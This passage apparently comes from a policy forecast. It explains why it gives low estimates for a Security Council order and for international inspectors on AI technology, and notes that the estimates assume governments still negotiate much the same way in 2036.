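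The estimate for a Council order is low because the order would require a change in American policy, but a single event could raise this estimate more than any of the others. The estimate for inspectors is lower still, because both countries would have to accept foreign access to their most valuable technology and engineers would have to finish developing inspection methods. All of these estimates depend on governments still negotiating in much the same way in 2036, which is uncertain if AI keeps advancing at its present speed.
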